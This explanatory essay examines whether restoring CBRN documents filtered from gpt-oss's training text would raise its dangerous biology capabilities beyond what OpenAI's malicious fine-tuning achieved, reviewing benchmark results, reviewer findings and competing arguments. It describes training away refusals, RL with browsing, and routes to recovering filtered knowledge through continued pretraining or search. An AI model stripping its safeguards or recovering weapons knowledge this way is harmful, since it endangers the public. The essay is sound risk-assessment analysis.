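# Knowledge and reasoning in dangerous AI capabilities: would restoring filtered CBRN documents add anything beyond reinforcement learning?

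## The question and the terms it needs

Language models get most of their knowledge from text, so some developers remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons before training. This CBRN filtering is meant to produce a model that cannot help anyone build such a weapon because it never learned how. OpenAI filtered the training text of gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Before the release, its researchers also trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and listed what they might have missed. They wrote that many harmful capabilities come from "synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning". Training the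 model on the removed documents might therefore have made it more dangerous than extra reinforcement learning did, but they did not test this.

The remark takes up only two sentences in a list of limitations, but it affects both the worst-case estimate and the case for filtering. OpenAI wanted to know the worst case, and the estimate contributed to its decision to release the model. If the missing documents would have added a lot, the true worst case is worse than the estimate. If they would have added nothing, the estimate stands, but the filtering gave little protection against an attacker who can run reinforcement learning.

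### How a model gets its knowledge

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Because it predicts the end of "the capital of Peru is" more accurately once its weights encode the answer, training on enough text stores a great many facts in the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The larger gpt-oss model needed 2.1 million chip-hours of training, by the figures in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), on a dataset of trillions of tokens.

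Post-training turns the result into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model examples of a task, such as questions with good answers, and trains it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), which needs no such examples, the model writes its own attempts, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. RL has worked especially well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and it has produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The gpt-oss models are reasoning models. OpenAI had already put them through a great deal of RL before Wallace and colleagues began, so the researchers added incremental RL, a further stage on a finished model. They named the whole exercise malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

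After a model is finished, a developer can train it further on added documents, again by plain text prediction. This is called continued pretraining, and companies and researchers often use it to make a general model better at one subject. A model trained only on the new subject tends to lose some of what it had learned before, so *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, mixed general text in with the security documents.

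Pretraining exposes the model to new text, which may contain facts that its weights lack. RL in its simplest form supplies only a grade for text the model could already write. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the usual account of fine-tuning in general, including RL, which is that it improves performance by letting a model use knowledge and capabilities it already has. If fine-tuning did nothing else, RL could never make up for a missing document. But this account generalises about a family of methods, and it fits less well when a model also reads web pages during RL, as one did at OpenAI.

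A model can find a fact in its weights or in its context, which is the text in front of it, including the user's question, any document the user pastes in, and whatever a search tool returns. Stored knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone. Researchers separate the two sources with closed-book tests, where the model gets only the question, and open-book tests, where it also gets a passage that contains the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put 1,000 questions to filtered and unfiltered models in both ways. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the closed-book test and came close to the unfiltered ones on the open-book test. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the same work by the research group that led it, compares the open-book condition to search with perfect retrieval. Real searches are worse because they miss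 pages or return misleading ones.

Pipe organ repair offers a harmless example. On a cold morning, an organ's trumpet stops sound sharp against the rest of the instrument. Three facts explain why: sound travels more slowly in cold air, a column of air sets the pitch in most organ pipes, and a vibrating metal tongue largely sets it in a trumpet pipe. The ordinary pipes therefore go flat in the cold while the trumpets stay roughly where they were. A model asked to explain this can fail because its weights lack the fact about the tongue, or because they hold all three facts but the model doesn't synthesize them. Synthesis means combining many separately learned facts into one usable answer. RL is a plausible remedy for missing synthesis, since practice at long chains of steps gives the model more chances to connect what it has, but a much less obvious remedy for a missing fact. A search tool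 could help supply the fact if the model looks up how trumpet pipes work and finds a decent page.

The organ question also shows that OpenAI's distinction between synthesising knowledge and reasoning is not sharp, because connecting three facts about pipes is reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word. Wallace and colleagues seem to mean that many harmful tasks require many facts but few reasoning steps, so a model is limited by missing facts before it is limited by weak reasoning.

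### Why developers filter, and why open weights matter

The older safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a user who gets around the refusal can still get it. Getting around refusals is not hard when anyone can download the model. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals on unsafe prompts to nearly zero with further RL, and earlier researchers had done the same to other models with supervised fine-tuning. EleutherAI reasons that even a model that never refuses is unlikely to be much help on a subject it knows nothing about. Developers who take this approach screen documents before pretraining, typically with keyword lists and automatic classifiers, and remove those that are flagged.

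Most leading laboratories now do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found no large developer that had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it had checked the effect. Filtering is easy to confuse with downsampling, which keeps a kind of text but trains the model on less of it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed documents that its CBRN filters caught and separately downsampled several biology datasets by about half. The question here concerns the removed documents.

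Underestimating the danger of gpt-oss would matter less if OpenAI had kept the model on its own servers. A company that runs its model behind an interface can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, and it can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the danger turns out to be greater than estimated. But gpt-oss is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters. (People often call such models open source, but the developer usually withholds the training data and code.) Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has released. It also cannot see who runs the copies or for what purpose. OpenAI likewise wrote in the gpt-oss model card that it could neither add protections nor revoke access once attackers had the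 weights.

This changes what a developer has to measure. For a hosted model, that is roughly the system as the company runs it, with its filters and monitors in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues argue that the developer should assess the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights by training them further. One such outsider is enough, because it can publish its version for others who could not have made it themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning, and estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. An error in the worst-case estimate can therefore involve a fairly capable system, and the developer has to find it before release.

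### The quantity in dispute

Let S(K, R, T) be a model's score on some test. K is 1 if the CBRN documents were in its training text and 0 if the developer filtered them out. R is 1 if the model went through the incremental RL stage and 0 if it did not. T is 1 if the model can search during the test and 0 if it cannot. What the documents would add beyond RL is then

S(1, 1, T) − S(0, 1, T).

If this difference is zero, RL fully substitutes for the documents on that test. If it is large, a developer who measured only the filtered model has underestimated the worst case.

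The gain from RL on a filtered model, S(0, 1, T) − S(0, 0, T), is easy to confuse with this difference. It can be large even when the documents would still add a lot. Suppose a developer removed every document about organ building from one model's training text, kept them for an otherwise identical model, and gave both a 100-question exam on organ repair. All the scores in this table are invented.

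| Organ documents in training (K) | Incremental RL (R) | Score without search (T = 0) | Score with search (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (0) | No (0) | 30 | 45 |
| No (0) | Yes (1) | 55 | 72 |
| Yes (1) | No (0) | 50 | 58 |
| Yes (1) | Yes (1) | 78 | 80 |

Without search, RL raises the filtered model's score from 30 to 55, and with both the documents and RL the model scores 78. The documents therefore add 23 points that RL did not supply, which the first two rows alone would not show. With search, RL raises the filtered model's score from 45 to 72, but the documents add only 8 more points because the model can look up most of the missing facts. How much the documents would add therefore depends on whether the attacker's model has a search tool.

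For gpt-oss, OpenAI has published the equivalent of the first two rows but nothing for the last two. Even careful work on the first two rows would not supply the missing results.

A difference of zero can arise because RL replaced the documents, because the documents never mattered on that test, or because both models are near full marks and have no room left to differ. If the documents never mattered, S(1, 0, T) and S(0, 0, T) would be equal too. A small difference may be noise. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their tests have error margins several points wide, so a true gain of three points could easily be missed.

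Refusals also distort the comparison, because a model that declines to answer scores nothing, whatever is in its weights. Part of the improvement OpenAI saw from RL in biology came from the model no longer declining. A fair comparison has to remove refusals from all four models first, so that R measures added skill rather than added willingness. R and T are also harder to separate in practice than in theory, because OpenAI's RL stage included training in web browsing, and some of what the model learned there may only show when it has a browser.

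### Two ways of putting the documents back

In the formula, K is either on or off, but there are two ways to turn it on. The developer can pretrain a second model from scratch with the documents left in, or someone can add the documents to the finished, filtered model through continued pretraining. The two models may not score the same.

In the first case, the model learns the documents among trillions of tokens of other text, including the ordinary chemistry and biology needed to understand them. In the second, it learns them late and all at once, which may displace other things it has learned, as with the subject-specific models above. The documents also come after the RL that taught the model to reason, so whoever adds them may have to repeat some of that RL to get the benefit.

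The limited evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on hazard-related biology, then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models improved but still scored below the model trained on unfiltered data from the start. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studied models of protein sequences, found that the filtering could be reversed at relatively low cost. Neither kind of model is much like gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 117 billion parameters and has had extensive RL training.

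The two routes also test different things. Pretraining from scratch is the cleaner experiment because it isolates the effect of the filter, the only difference between the twins. For a model the size of gpt-oss, only a large developer could afford it. An attacker could, however, add documents afterwards. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could do a lot of further training but could not pretrain a model of this class from scratch. Such an adversary would also lack OpenAI's discarded documents and would have to collect others. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good enough text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation. The relevant measure for this route is the recovery cost, meaning the training text, computation or money needed to bring a filtered model up to the level of its unfiltered twin.

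OpenAI's phrase "additional pre-training" suggests that its researchers had the second route in mind. A high S(1, 1, T) for a model pretrained from scratch would show that the documents are valuable, but not that an attacker could get the same value by adding them later.

### What the score stands for

Researchers measure S with proxy benchmarks, which use harmless or less harmful questions to stand in for the dangerous capability, because it would be irresponsible to ask a model to help build a weapon and see whether the weapon works. The best-known in this area is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. They chose knowledge that someone would learn on the way to hazardous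 knowledge, alongside it or as one component of it, and removed anything sensitive. The idea is that a model which lacks this neighbouring knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

Li and colleagues are clear that a low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with a weapon, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine the facts it has in the right sequence of steps. Because WMDP tests stored knowledge and hardly tests synthesis, it favors documents in a comparison with RL. The benefit of restoring documents should be most visible on WMDP, while any effect RL has on a model's ability to connect facts will mostly not show up in the score. A test that requires finding a fault in a long experimental procedure could favor RL instead.

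A model can also learn to beat chance on multiple-choice questions without learning any biology. Guessing among four options should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They therefore also report results on a subset of 868 questions, which excludes those that other models could answer from the options alone.

Governments and developers care about uplift, which even a perfect proxy would not measure. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than a similar person does with books, a search engine and the models already available. Under OpenAI's threshold, a model has "High" capability in biology when it gives novices meaningful "counterfactual uplift" towards making known biological threats. S measures how a model does on an exam, so a rise in S need not mean a rise in uplift. For example,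 a search tool may raise a filtered model's score a lot, but as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who could use that tool through the model could also use it directly. If the missing facts are easy to find, the model saves the person some time. If they are scattered over hundreds of papers that a novice would not know how to find or read, a model that has already learned them may give much more uplift, even at the same score.

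## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

To estimate a worst case, Wallace and colleagues imitated a skilled outsider with a seven-figure computing budget, strong RL infrastructure, and the ability to collect training data on a dangerous subject. They used OpenAI's own best RL methods because they wanted to know what the most sophisticated outsiders could do.

The assumed budget of $8 million is large relative to the cost of training the model. It would pay for the 2.1 million chip-hours of the main training run at just under $4 each. This excludes failed runs, staff and data, and the attacker is assumed to be unable to pretrain such a model for lack of expertise as well as money. However, continued pretraining on a limited set of documents would cost far less than a full run, so the assumed budget did not rule it out.

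### The two training stages

The researchers began with a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model and kept it at its highest reasoning setting. Because the model had already been through a lot of RL, they did not expect its general ability to change much, but they hoped for gains in the dangerous subjects.

The anti-refusal stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. With light tuning, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This version is a better baseline than the released model for judging what further training added.

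The biology stage combined browsing with practice on biology tasks. During RL, the model learned to alternate between reasoning, calling a web browser and reading the results. OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing raised biology scores substantially, so the researchers focused on it. The practice tasks came from public question sets, internal sets built with specialists, and a synthetic set in which o3, another OpenAI model, planted errors in laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. The researchers added the synthetic set because early experiments showed the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols.

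The public question sets included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. Training on them was reasonable for an attacker trying to get the most out of the model, but it spoiled WMDP as a test of that model. The benefit of restored documents should be easiest to see on WMDP, which is not among the eight biology tests that Wallace and colleagues report.

OpenAI's researchers did no continued pretraining on the filtered documents or any other biology text. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI calls incremental RL "the most apt technical approach" but doesn't compare it to continued pretraining. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning only in cybersecurity, where it brought no improvement. Their biology result therefore applies to only one training method, using data that they describe as fairly small and incomplete in the skills it covered.

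### What the biology tests ask

OpenAI used four of its own biology tests, which differ in how much they depend on the kind of text a CBRN filter removes.

Biorisk Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test written with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions concern things that people in the field know but rarely write down, so finding an answer might mean tracking down a paper's author. OpenAI never published the questions, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The most common answer among a group of experts was right 80% of the time, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%.

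Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about how to create a biological threat, which a language model grades against detailed rubrics. The expert baseline is about 20%. This is the only internal test on which the released model often refused to answer.

OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions. Each one introduces a serious error into a commonly published laboratory protocol, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the test as a baseline, and their median score was 42%. OpenAI compares its models with a higher figure, 54%. Wallace and colleagues describe that figure as the 80th percentile of experts, while OpenAI describes it in the model card as the experts' consensus score.

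For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, experts wrote out 52 protocols that they had used in their own laboratories and that could not be found online, with three questions about errors in each. Twelve PhD scientists answered a subset with one question per protocol, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks from new technology, supplied four more tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers knowledge needed to work with pathogens that experts selected, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting experiments. The researchers used only its 101 text-only questions because gpt-oss cannot process images. World-Class Biology has 70 open questions that often require knowledge few specialists have. In a later evaluation of newer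 OpenAI models, SecureBio describes its static question-and-answer tests as assessing "model knowledge".

Missing CBRN documents should matter most on the pathogen test, VCT and the long written answers, which are all close to the subject the filter targeted. They should matter less on ProtocolQA, since a filter for weapons text is unlikely to remove common laboratory protocols. Restoring every filtered document could not supply the protocols in TroubleshootingBench, because they were never online, but related documents might still help a model recognise the errors.

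### Results

The table shows the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues report on the four internal tests. The first four rows are versions of gpt-oss, and each version after the first adds something to the one above it.

| Model or group | Tacit Knowledge | Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, as trained for release | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
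| with anti-refusal training | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| and browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| and extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, anti-refusal, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

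OpenAI chose o3 as the main comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology. The fully tuned gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA, 6.5 points below on TroubleshootingBench, and about the same on the other two tests. Wallace and colleagues write that it scored one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but their plotted scores put it about one point below, and OpenAI also names o3 as the best model on that test. A one-point difference in either direction is too small to matter here.

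On SecureBio's four tests, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave it longer design tasks and questioned it by hand. According to OpenAI, the model showed less reliability and depth than o3 in that wider assessment.

These comparisons date from the summer of 2025. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released that July, as High in biology, so even then o3 was not the limit of what its models could do. The narrower finding that mattered for the release was that RL had not brought gpt-oss up to the level of o3, a model OpenAI considered acceptable.

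The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was, on average, the strongest of the open-weight models of the time. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, while the differences on Gryphon Free Response were within the noise. But the comparison is uneven because the other models had no malicious fine-tuning and, in the table, no browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimate how dangerous those models could become. They don't say whether the other developers had filtered their training text, so DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen can't serve as unfiltered counterparts to gpt-oss.

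#### Where the gain came from

The difference between the first and fourth rows is large only on Gryphon Free Response, mostly because the model stopped refusing. In explaining why their cybersecurity results barely improved, Wallace and colleagues remark that anti-refusal training and the browsing tool account for most of the improvement in biology. The table supports this. Browsing added 8.4 points on Tacit Knowledge and between 0.9 and 4.4 on the other tests. The extra biology training then added 0.3 points on Tacit Knowledge, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 4.6 on Gryphon Free Response.

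If the third and fourth rows differ only in that extra training, the increase from the third to the fourth is S(0, 1, 1) − S(0, 0, 1), the gain from RL for a filtered model that can search. The increase is small on every test, and some of it may be noise. If the third row already includes some of the browsing training, RL contributed more than this increase.

Either way, the gain was modest. The phrase "further gains over incremental RL," in the remark about restoring the documents, therefore sets a low bar on these tests, even though RL is the method behind the recent progress in reasoning. Restored documents could match what the extra biology training added by raising scores a few points, though they might not have done so. A small gain from RL does not by itself mean that missing facts were holding the model back. The training set may have been too small, or the earlier RL may already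 have taught the model most of what such practice can teach.

In the cybersecurity half of the study, the model almost never refused to begin with, and browsing hardly helped. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to poor time management, trouble with tools, or giving up on a promising approach too soon, rather than to gaps in security knowledge. Their claim that harmful capabilities often come from knowledge instead of reasoning therefore fits biology better than cybersecurity.

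#### Majority voting

The researchers also tested whether using more computation when answering would help. They used a method they call consensus@k, in which k copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently and the most common answer is final. Increasing k did not improve the score on Tacit Knowledge.

Majority voting corrects occasional mistakes. If a model answers a question correctly in two-thirds of its attempts, the majority answer will usually be right. Voting doesn't help with questions the model gets wrong most of the time. The flat result therefore suggests that gpt-oss lost few points to occasional mistakes on this test. A lack of relevant facts would explain this, but so would consistently drawing the same wrong conclusion from the right facts. The check covers a single test, so it only slightly supports the view that knowledge was the limit.

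### The comparison with o4-mini

Only one result in the study concerns the effect of changing the pretraining text. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI reasoning model that scores about the same on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology. After giving o4-mini the same anti-refusal training, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general scores would predict.

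OpenAI's researchers discuss this result under the heading of filtering and conclude that filtering the pretraining data "did not lead to easy wins", but their caption attributes the result to downsampling. OpenAI did both to the gpt-oss text, using a CBRN filter it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The researchers say only that o4-mini lacked the same downsampling, not that it lacked the filter.

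o4-mini may well have had the filter. OpenAI built it for a model released before o4-mini and reused it for gpt-oss afterwards, so it would be a little odd to have left it out of o4-mini. If both models had the filter, K is 0 for both, and we can't learn from their similar scores what the filtered documents would add. If o4-mini did not have it, the similar scores would be evidence that the filter made little difference on these tests, though every other difference between the models could also have affected the scores.

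Halving a dataset is also a much milder intervention than removing a subject. Suppose that downsampling drops each document with a probability of one half, independently of the others. A fact that appears in n documents then survives in at least one of them with probability

1 − (1/2)ⁿ.

If half of all documents are removed at random, a fact that appears in three of them has an 87.5% chance of surviving in at least one, and a fact that appears in ten has a 99.9% chance, though a model that sees a fact half as often may learn it less well. A filter that selects by subject can remove every copy. If a technique for repairing organ pipes appears only in three repair manuals, a filter for organ repair will remove all three. The physics of vibrating air columns will survive either treatment because thousands of other documents explain it. So even if halving general biology text did not weaken gpt-oss,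 removing the specialised documents could have weakened it considerably.

The two models also differ outside biology. On SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss answered 16.8% correctly without a browser and o4-mini 23.4%. On PersonQA, which asks about people, the scores were 29.8% and 35.6%. OpenAI attributes these gaps to smaller models having less knowledge of the world. Yet gpt-oss did far better than o4-mini on HealthBench, a test built on realistic health conversations. Because o4-mini was ahead in general recall and gpt-oss in a field close to biology, it is hard to say what biology score gpt-oss would have had if OpenAI had not filtered its training data.

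The gap in general recall also raises a doubt about the biology tests. If they measured recall the way SimpleQA does, gpt-oss should have been somewhat behind on them even with the full datasets. It was not behind, which could mean that it is unusually strong in biology for its size, that the tests depend more on reasoning than on stored facts, or that the models looked up the facts they were missing. In either of the last two cases, the comparison would be a poor way to detect the loss of any text.

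Some outside readers nevertheless took the scores as a sign that the filter had done little. *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, an online post, argues this from the virology results in particular. The post describes hoping that filtering virology text would greatly lower VCT scores and seeing no sign that it had. It guesses that the filter had very little effect, but still gives about a 40% chance to a large one. That much doubt seems fair, because without an unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether filtering lowered its VCT score.

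One reply to the post notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much text it removed or how sophisticated the filter was. If the filter caught little, scores would be unchanged simply because the model still saw most of the material. Another commenter argues that developers trained gpt-oss to do well on standard benchmarks, and that it falls behind o4-mini on private or unusual ones. The commenter gives no figures, but if the claim is right, the two models could score similarly on tests that resemble published ones and still differ in what they know.

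### Two statements about further pretraining

Wallace and colleagues suggest, based on the o4-mini comparison, that attackers "may not be able to get quick wins" by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology data. A few pages later, they acknowledge as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might bring further gains, which seems to conflict with the earlier remark.

The two remarks can both be true. The passage on quick wins is about biology text in general, which gpt-oss had seen plenty of even after the halving, while the limitation is about particular documents, of which it had perhaps seen very few. Also, a gain that required carefully collecting text and repeating some RL would not be a quick win, but it would still belong in a worst-case estimate. Both remarks are guesses about an experiment that OpenAI does not report having run.

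The two remarks do support different conclusions about whether to worry. The first rests on the o4-mini result, which comes from halving general biology text, so it gives almost no reason to expect that restoring the CBRN documents would do little. Because of the heading, readers may treat that result as a test of "filtering" and wrongly think it mostly answers the limitation. The limitation itself has no experimental evidence behind it. It rests on the researchers' view that many harmful tasks depend on knowledge, which is plausible and at least compatible with their weak results from extra biology RL.

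### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR published its own account, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, but METR writes that the approval process did not alter its conclusions.

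METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. According to METR, OpenAI said in the model card that it had adopted nine of the 17. But the card gives only combined figures for all the reviewers, with 11 of 22 recommendations acted on, and METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, added the synthetic data on debugging protocols, and built TroubleshootingBench as a test that models could not have seen before. These changes improved the estimate without changing what it measured. OpenAI and METR describe no recommendations about continued pretraining or the filtered documents.

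The review's rules made such a recommendation unlikely. OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Pretraining a second gpt-oss with the documents left in would have taken much longer. Adding the documents to the finished model might have met both conditions, since OpenAI presumably still had them or could rerun its filter to find them. But this would have left little time to repeat the RL and test the result.

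OpenAI first tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, and METR, one of the reviewers, saw preliminary results and transcripts. But in the published comparison, o4-mini received only the anti-refusal training. Scores for both gpt-oss and o4-mini after the full biology stage would have shown whether RL narrows or widens any gap left by the pretraining data. Even then, readers could not have isolated the effect of the CBRN filter unless OpenAI also said whether it had filtered o4-mini's pretraining data.

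METR's most persistent complaint was about the threshold for High capability. It focused on ProtocolQA because that was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the worst case would have to be to change OpenAI's conclusion. If the threshold were the expert baselines in the table, the tuned gpt-oss would have needed about 26 more points on ProtocolQA and 11 more on TroubleshootingBench. Restoring the weapons documents seems unlikely to raise scores that much on tests of ordinary laboratory work. But OpenAI says it decides by a holistic judgment, in which a large rise on a test closer to the filtered subject might count just as much.

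OpenAI describes the filter in the gpt-oss model card but reports no test of a model with the documents restored. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, with an abstract that covers the same experiments and mentions no new pretraining experiment. Wallace and colleagues had originally ended the abstract by writing that the results "contributed to our decision" to release gpt-oss. In the ICLR version, they write that the results "led us to believe" that the net new harm from release was limited.

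METR notes in a footnote that OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider whether someone with more resources than its assumed attacker could increase the model's dangerous capabilities, by accident or on purpose. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own legitimate work and then publish the new weights, which others could use as a starting point. Such a company would have specialised text and a commercial reason to train on it.

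## Three answers and where they part

OpenAI has not published a test of gpt-oss with the filtered documents restored, so any prediction of the result has to rest on other evidence. Some people think the documents would add a lot, because a model cannot combine facts it never learned. Others think a strong reasoning model would infer or look up most of what it was missing. Some biosecurity researchers think neither the documents nor RL would matter much, because a lack of materials, hands-on skill and organisation is what stops people from making weapons. Most of these people were writing about filtering or weapons in general, so applying their views to gpt-oss requires further inference.

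### The documents would add a lot

Wallace and colleagues raised this possibility in their list of limitations, but the fullest reasoning for it comes from the researchers who trained the *Deep Ignorance* models. Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, had long wondered whether stopping an AI system from helping with a biological weapon could be as simple as never teaching it how, according to Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* Applied to gpt-oss, the argument goes like this:

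1. Many dangerous tasks require a large number of specific facts and comparatively little reasoning.
2. A model learns those facts from a small share of its training documents, and cannot deduce them from general science.
3. A CBRN filter removes most of those documents.
4. RL rewards answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it cannot teach a fact that never turns up in the model's attempts.
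5. Search only partly replaces stored knowledge, because the model has to know what to look for and then find it.

After the same RL, a model trained on the documents would therefore score well above one trained without them, with or without a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues proposed the claim about a small share of documents as a hypothesis to explain conflicting results. Filtering biology text out of training data had made models harder to attack, but when two other research groups filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without precise knowledge, while scientific knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents". For example, a model can pick up sarcasm from almost any comment section, but it can learn the wind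 pressure a particular organ builder used only from the few documents that record it.

The claim about RL is easiest to see with a fact that nobody could work out. Suppose the answer to a question is a four-digit number that the model has never seen. Each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰,

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases RL has nothing to reward. Even a lucky guess teaches the model only that one number, which is no help with the next question. Skills are different, because a model that learns to check its steps on one problem will probably do better on others too.

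I would put the least weight on the claim about what dangerous tasks require, since Wallace and colleagues offer no measurement to support it.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, had no RL training and answered multiple-choice questions, so their results do not show whether a much better reasoner would have compensated for the missing facts.

### A strong reasoner would make up the loss

Critics of filtering have made this case mostly in informal online debate. Their argument has fewer steps:

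1. A CBRN filter leaves most general chemistry and biology in place, because removing it would make the model much less useful for ordinary science.
2. Many of the missing facts follow from that science. People worked them out once, so a good enough reasoner could do it again.
3. A model with a search tool can look up many of the facts it cannot infer.
4. RL makes a model better at both inference and search.

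If so, a filtered model would end up close to its unfiltered twin after RL, and the gap would shrink as models improved.

Filters select documents by subject, but a subject can often be described without its name. Suppose a developer removed every document about harmoniums. A user could still ask for a small keyboard instrument that blows air past metal reeds, and a model that understood bellows and reeds might design a decent one. It would use the same abilities that make it good at designing other things, so the developer could not remove its ability to design a harmonium without damaging much else. This argument is weakest where it assumes that a model could work out again what people once worked out. People had workshops, laboratories and years of failed attempts to learn from. Some facts, such as which glue fails after twenty years in a damp church, can be learned only by observation.

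Participants in the online debate also disagree about whether there is any evidence that better models infer what a filter removed. One side points out that nobody has demonstrated it, and the other replies, reasonably, that a good argument is already some evidence. The published trends suggest that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering became more effective as models grew, and the largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered ones to reach the same level in the removed subject. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a related method that confines a subject to a part of the model that the developer can delete. The gap between models with and without that part widened as they grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, Anthropic measured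 how well the models predicted text, not how well they worked through problems, and a long course of RL might still change the results.

Restoring documents might also add little because the filter never removed much. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports lowering a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. That is a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but fewer than three percentage points. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be "so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly". Whether the model inferred the missing facts or had them all along hardly affects the gpt-oss estimate, but it matters a great deal to the next developer. A broader filter could remove what the first one missed, but would do less against a model that reconstructs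 what it lacks.

Search may be the more serious problem for filtering. Even a perfect filter does little if the model can find the same facts online, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models nearly caught up when given the relevant passage. Critics add that to stop a model from searching for dangerous facts, a developer would have to train it not to or monitor what it does, and a developer who could do either reliably would not need the filter. This argument works fairly well for hosted models. With open weights, an attacker can remove the training and nobody is monitoring the model, so the developer has no good defence against search, but this does not show that filtering is redundant.

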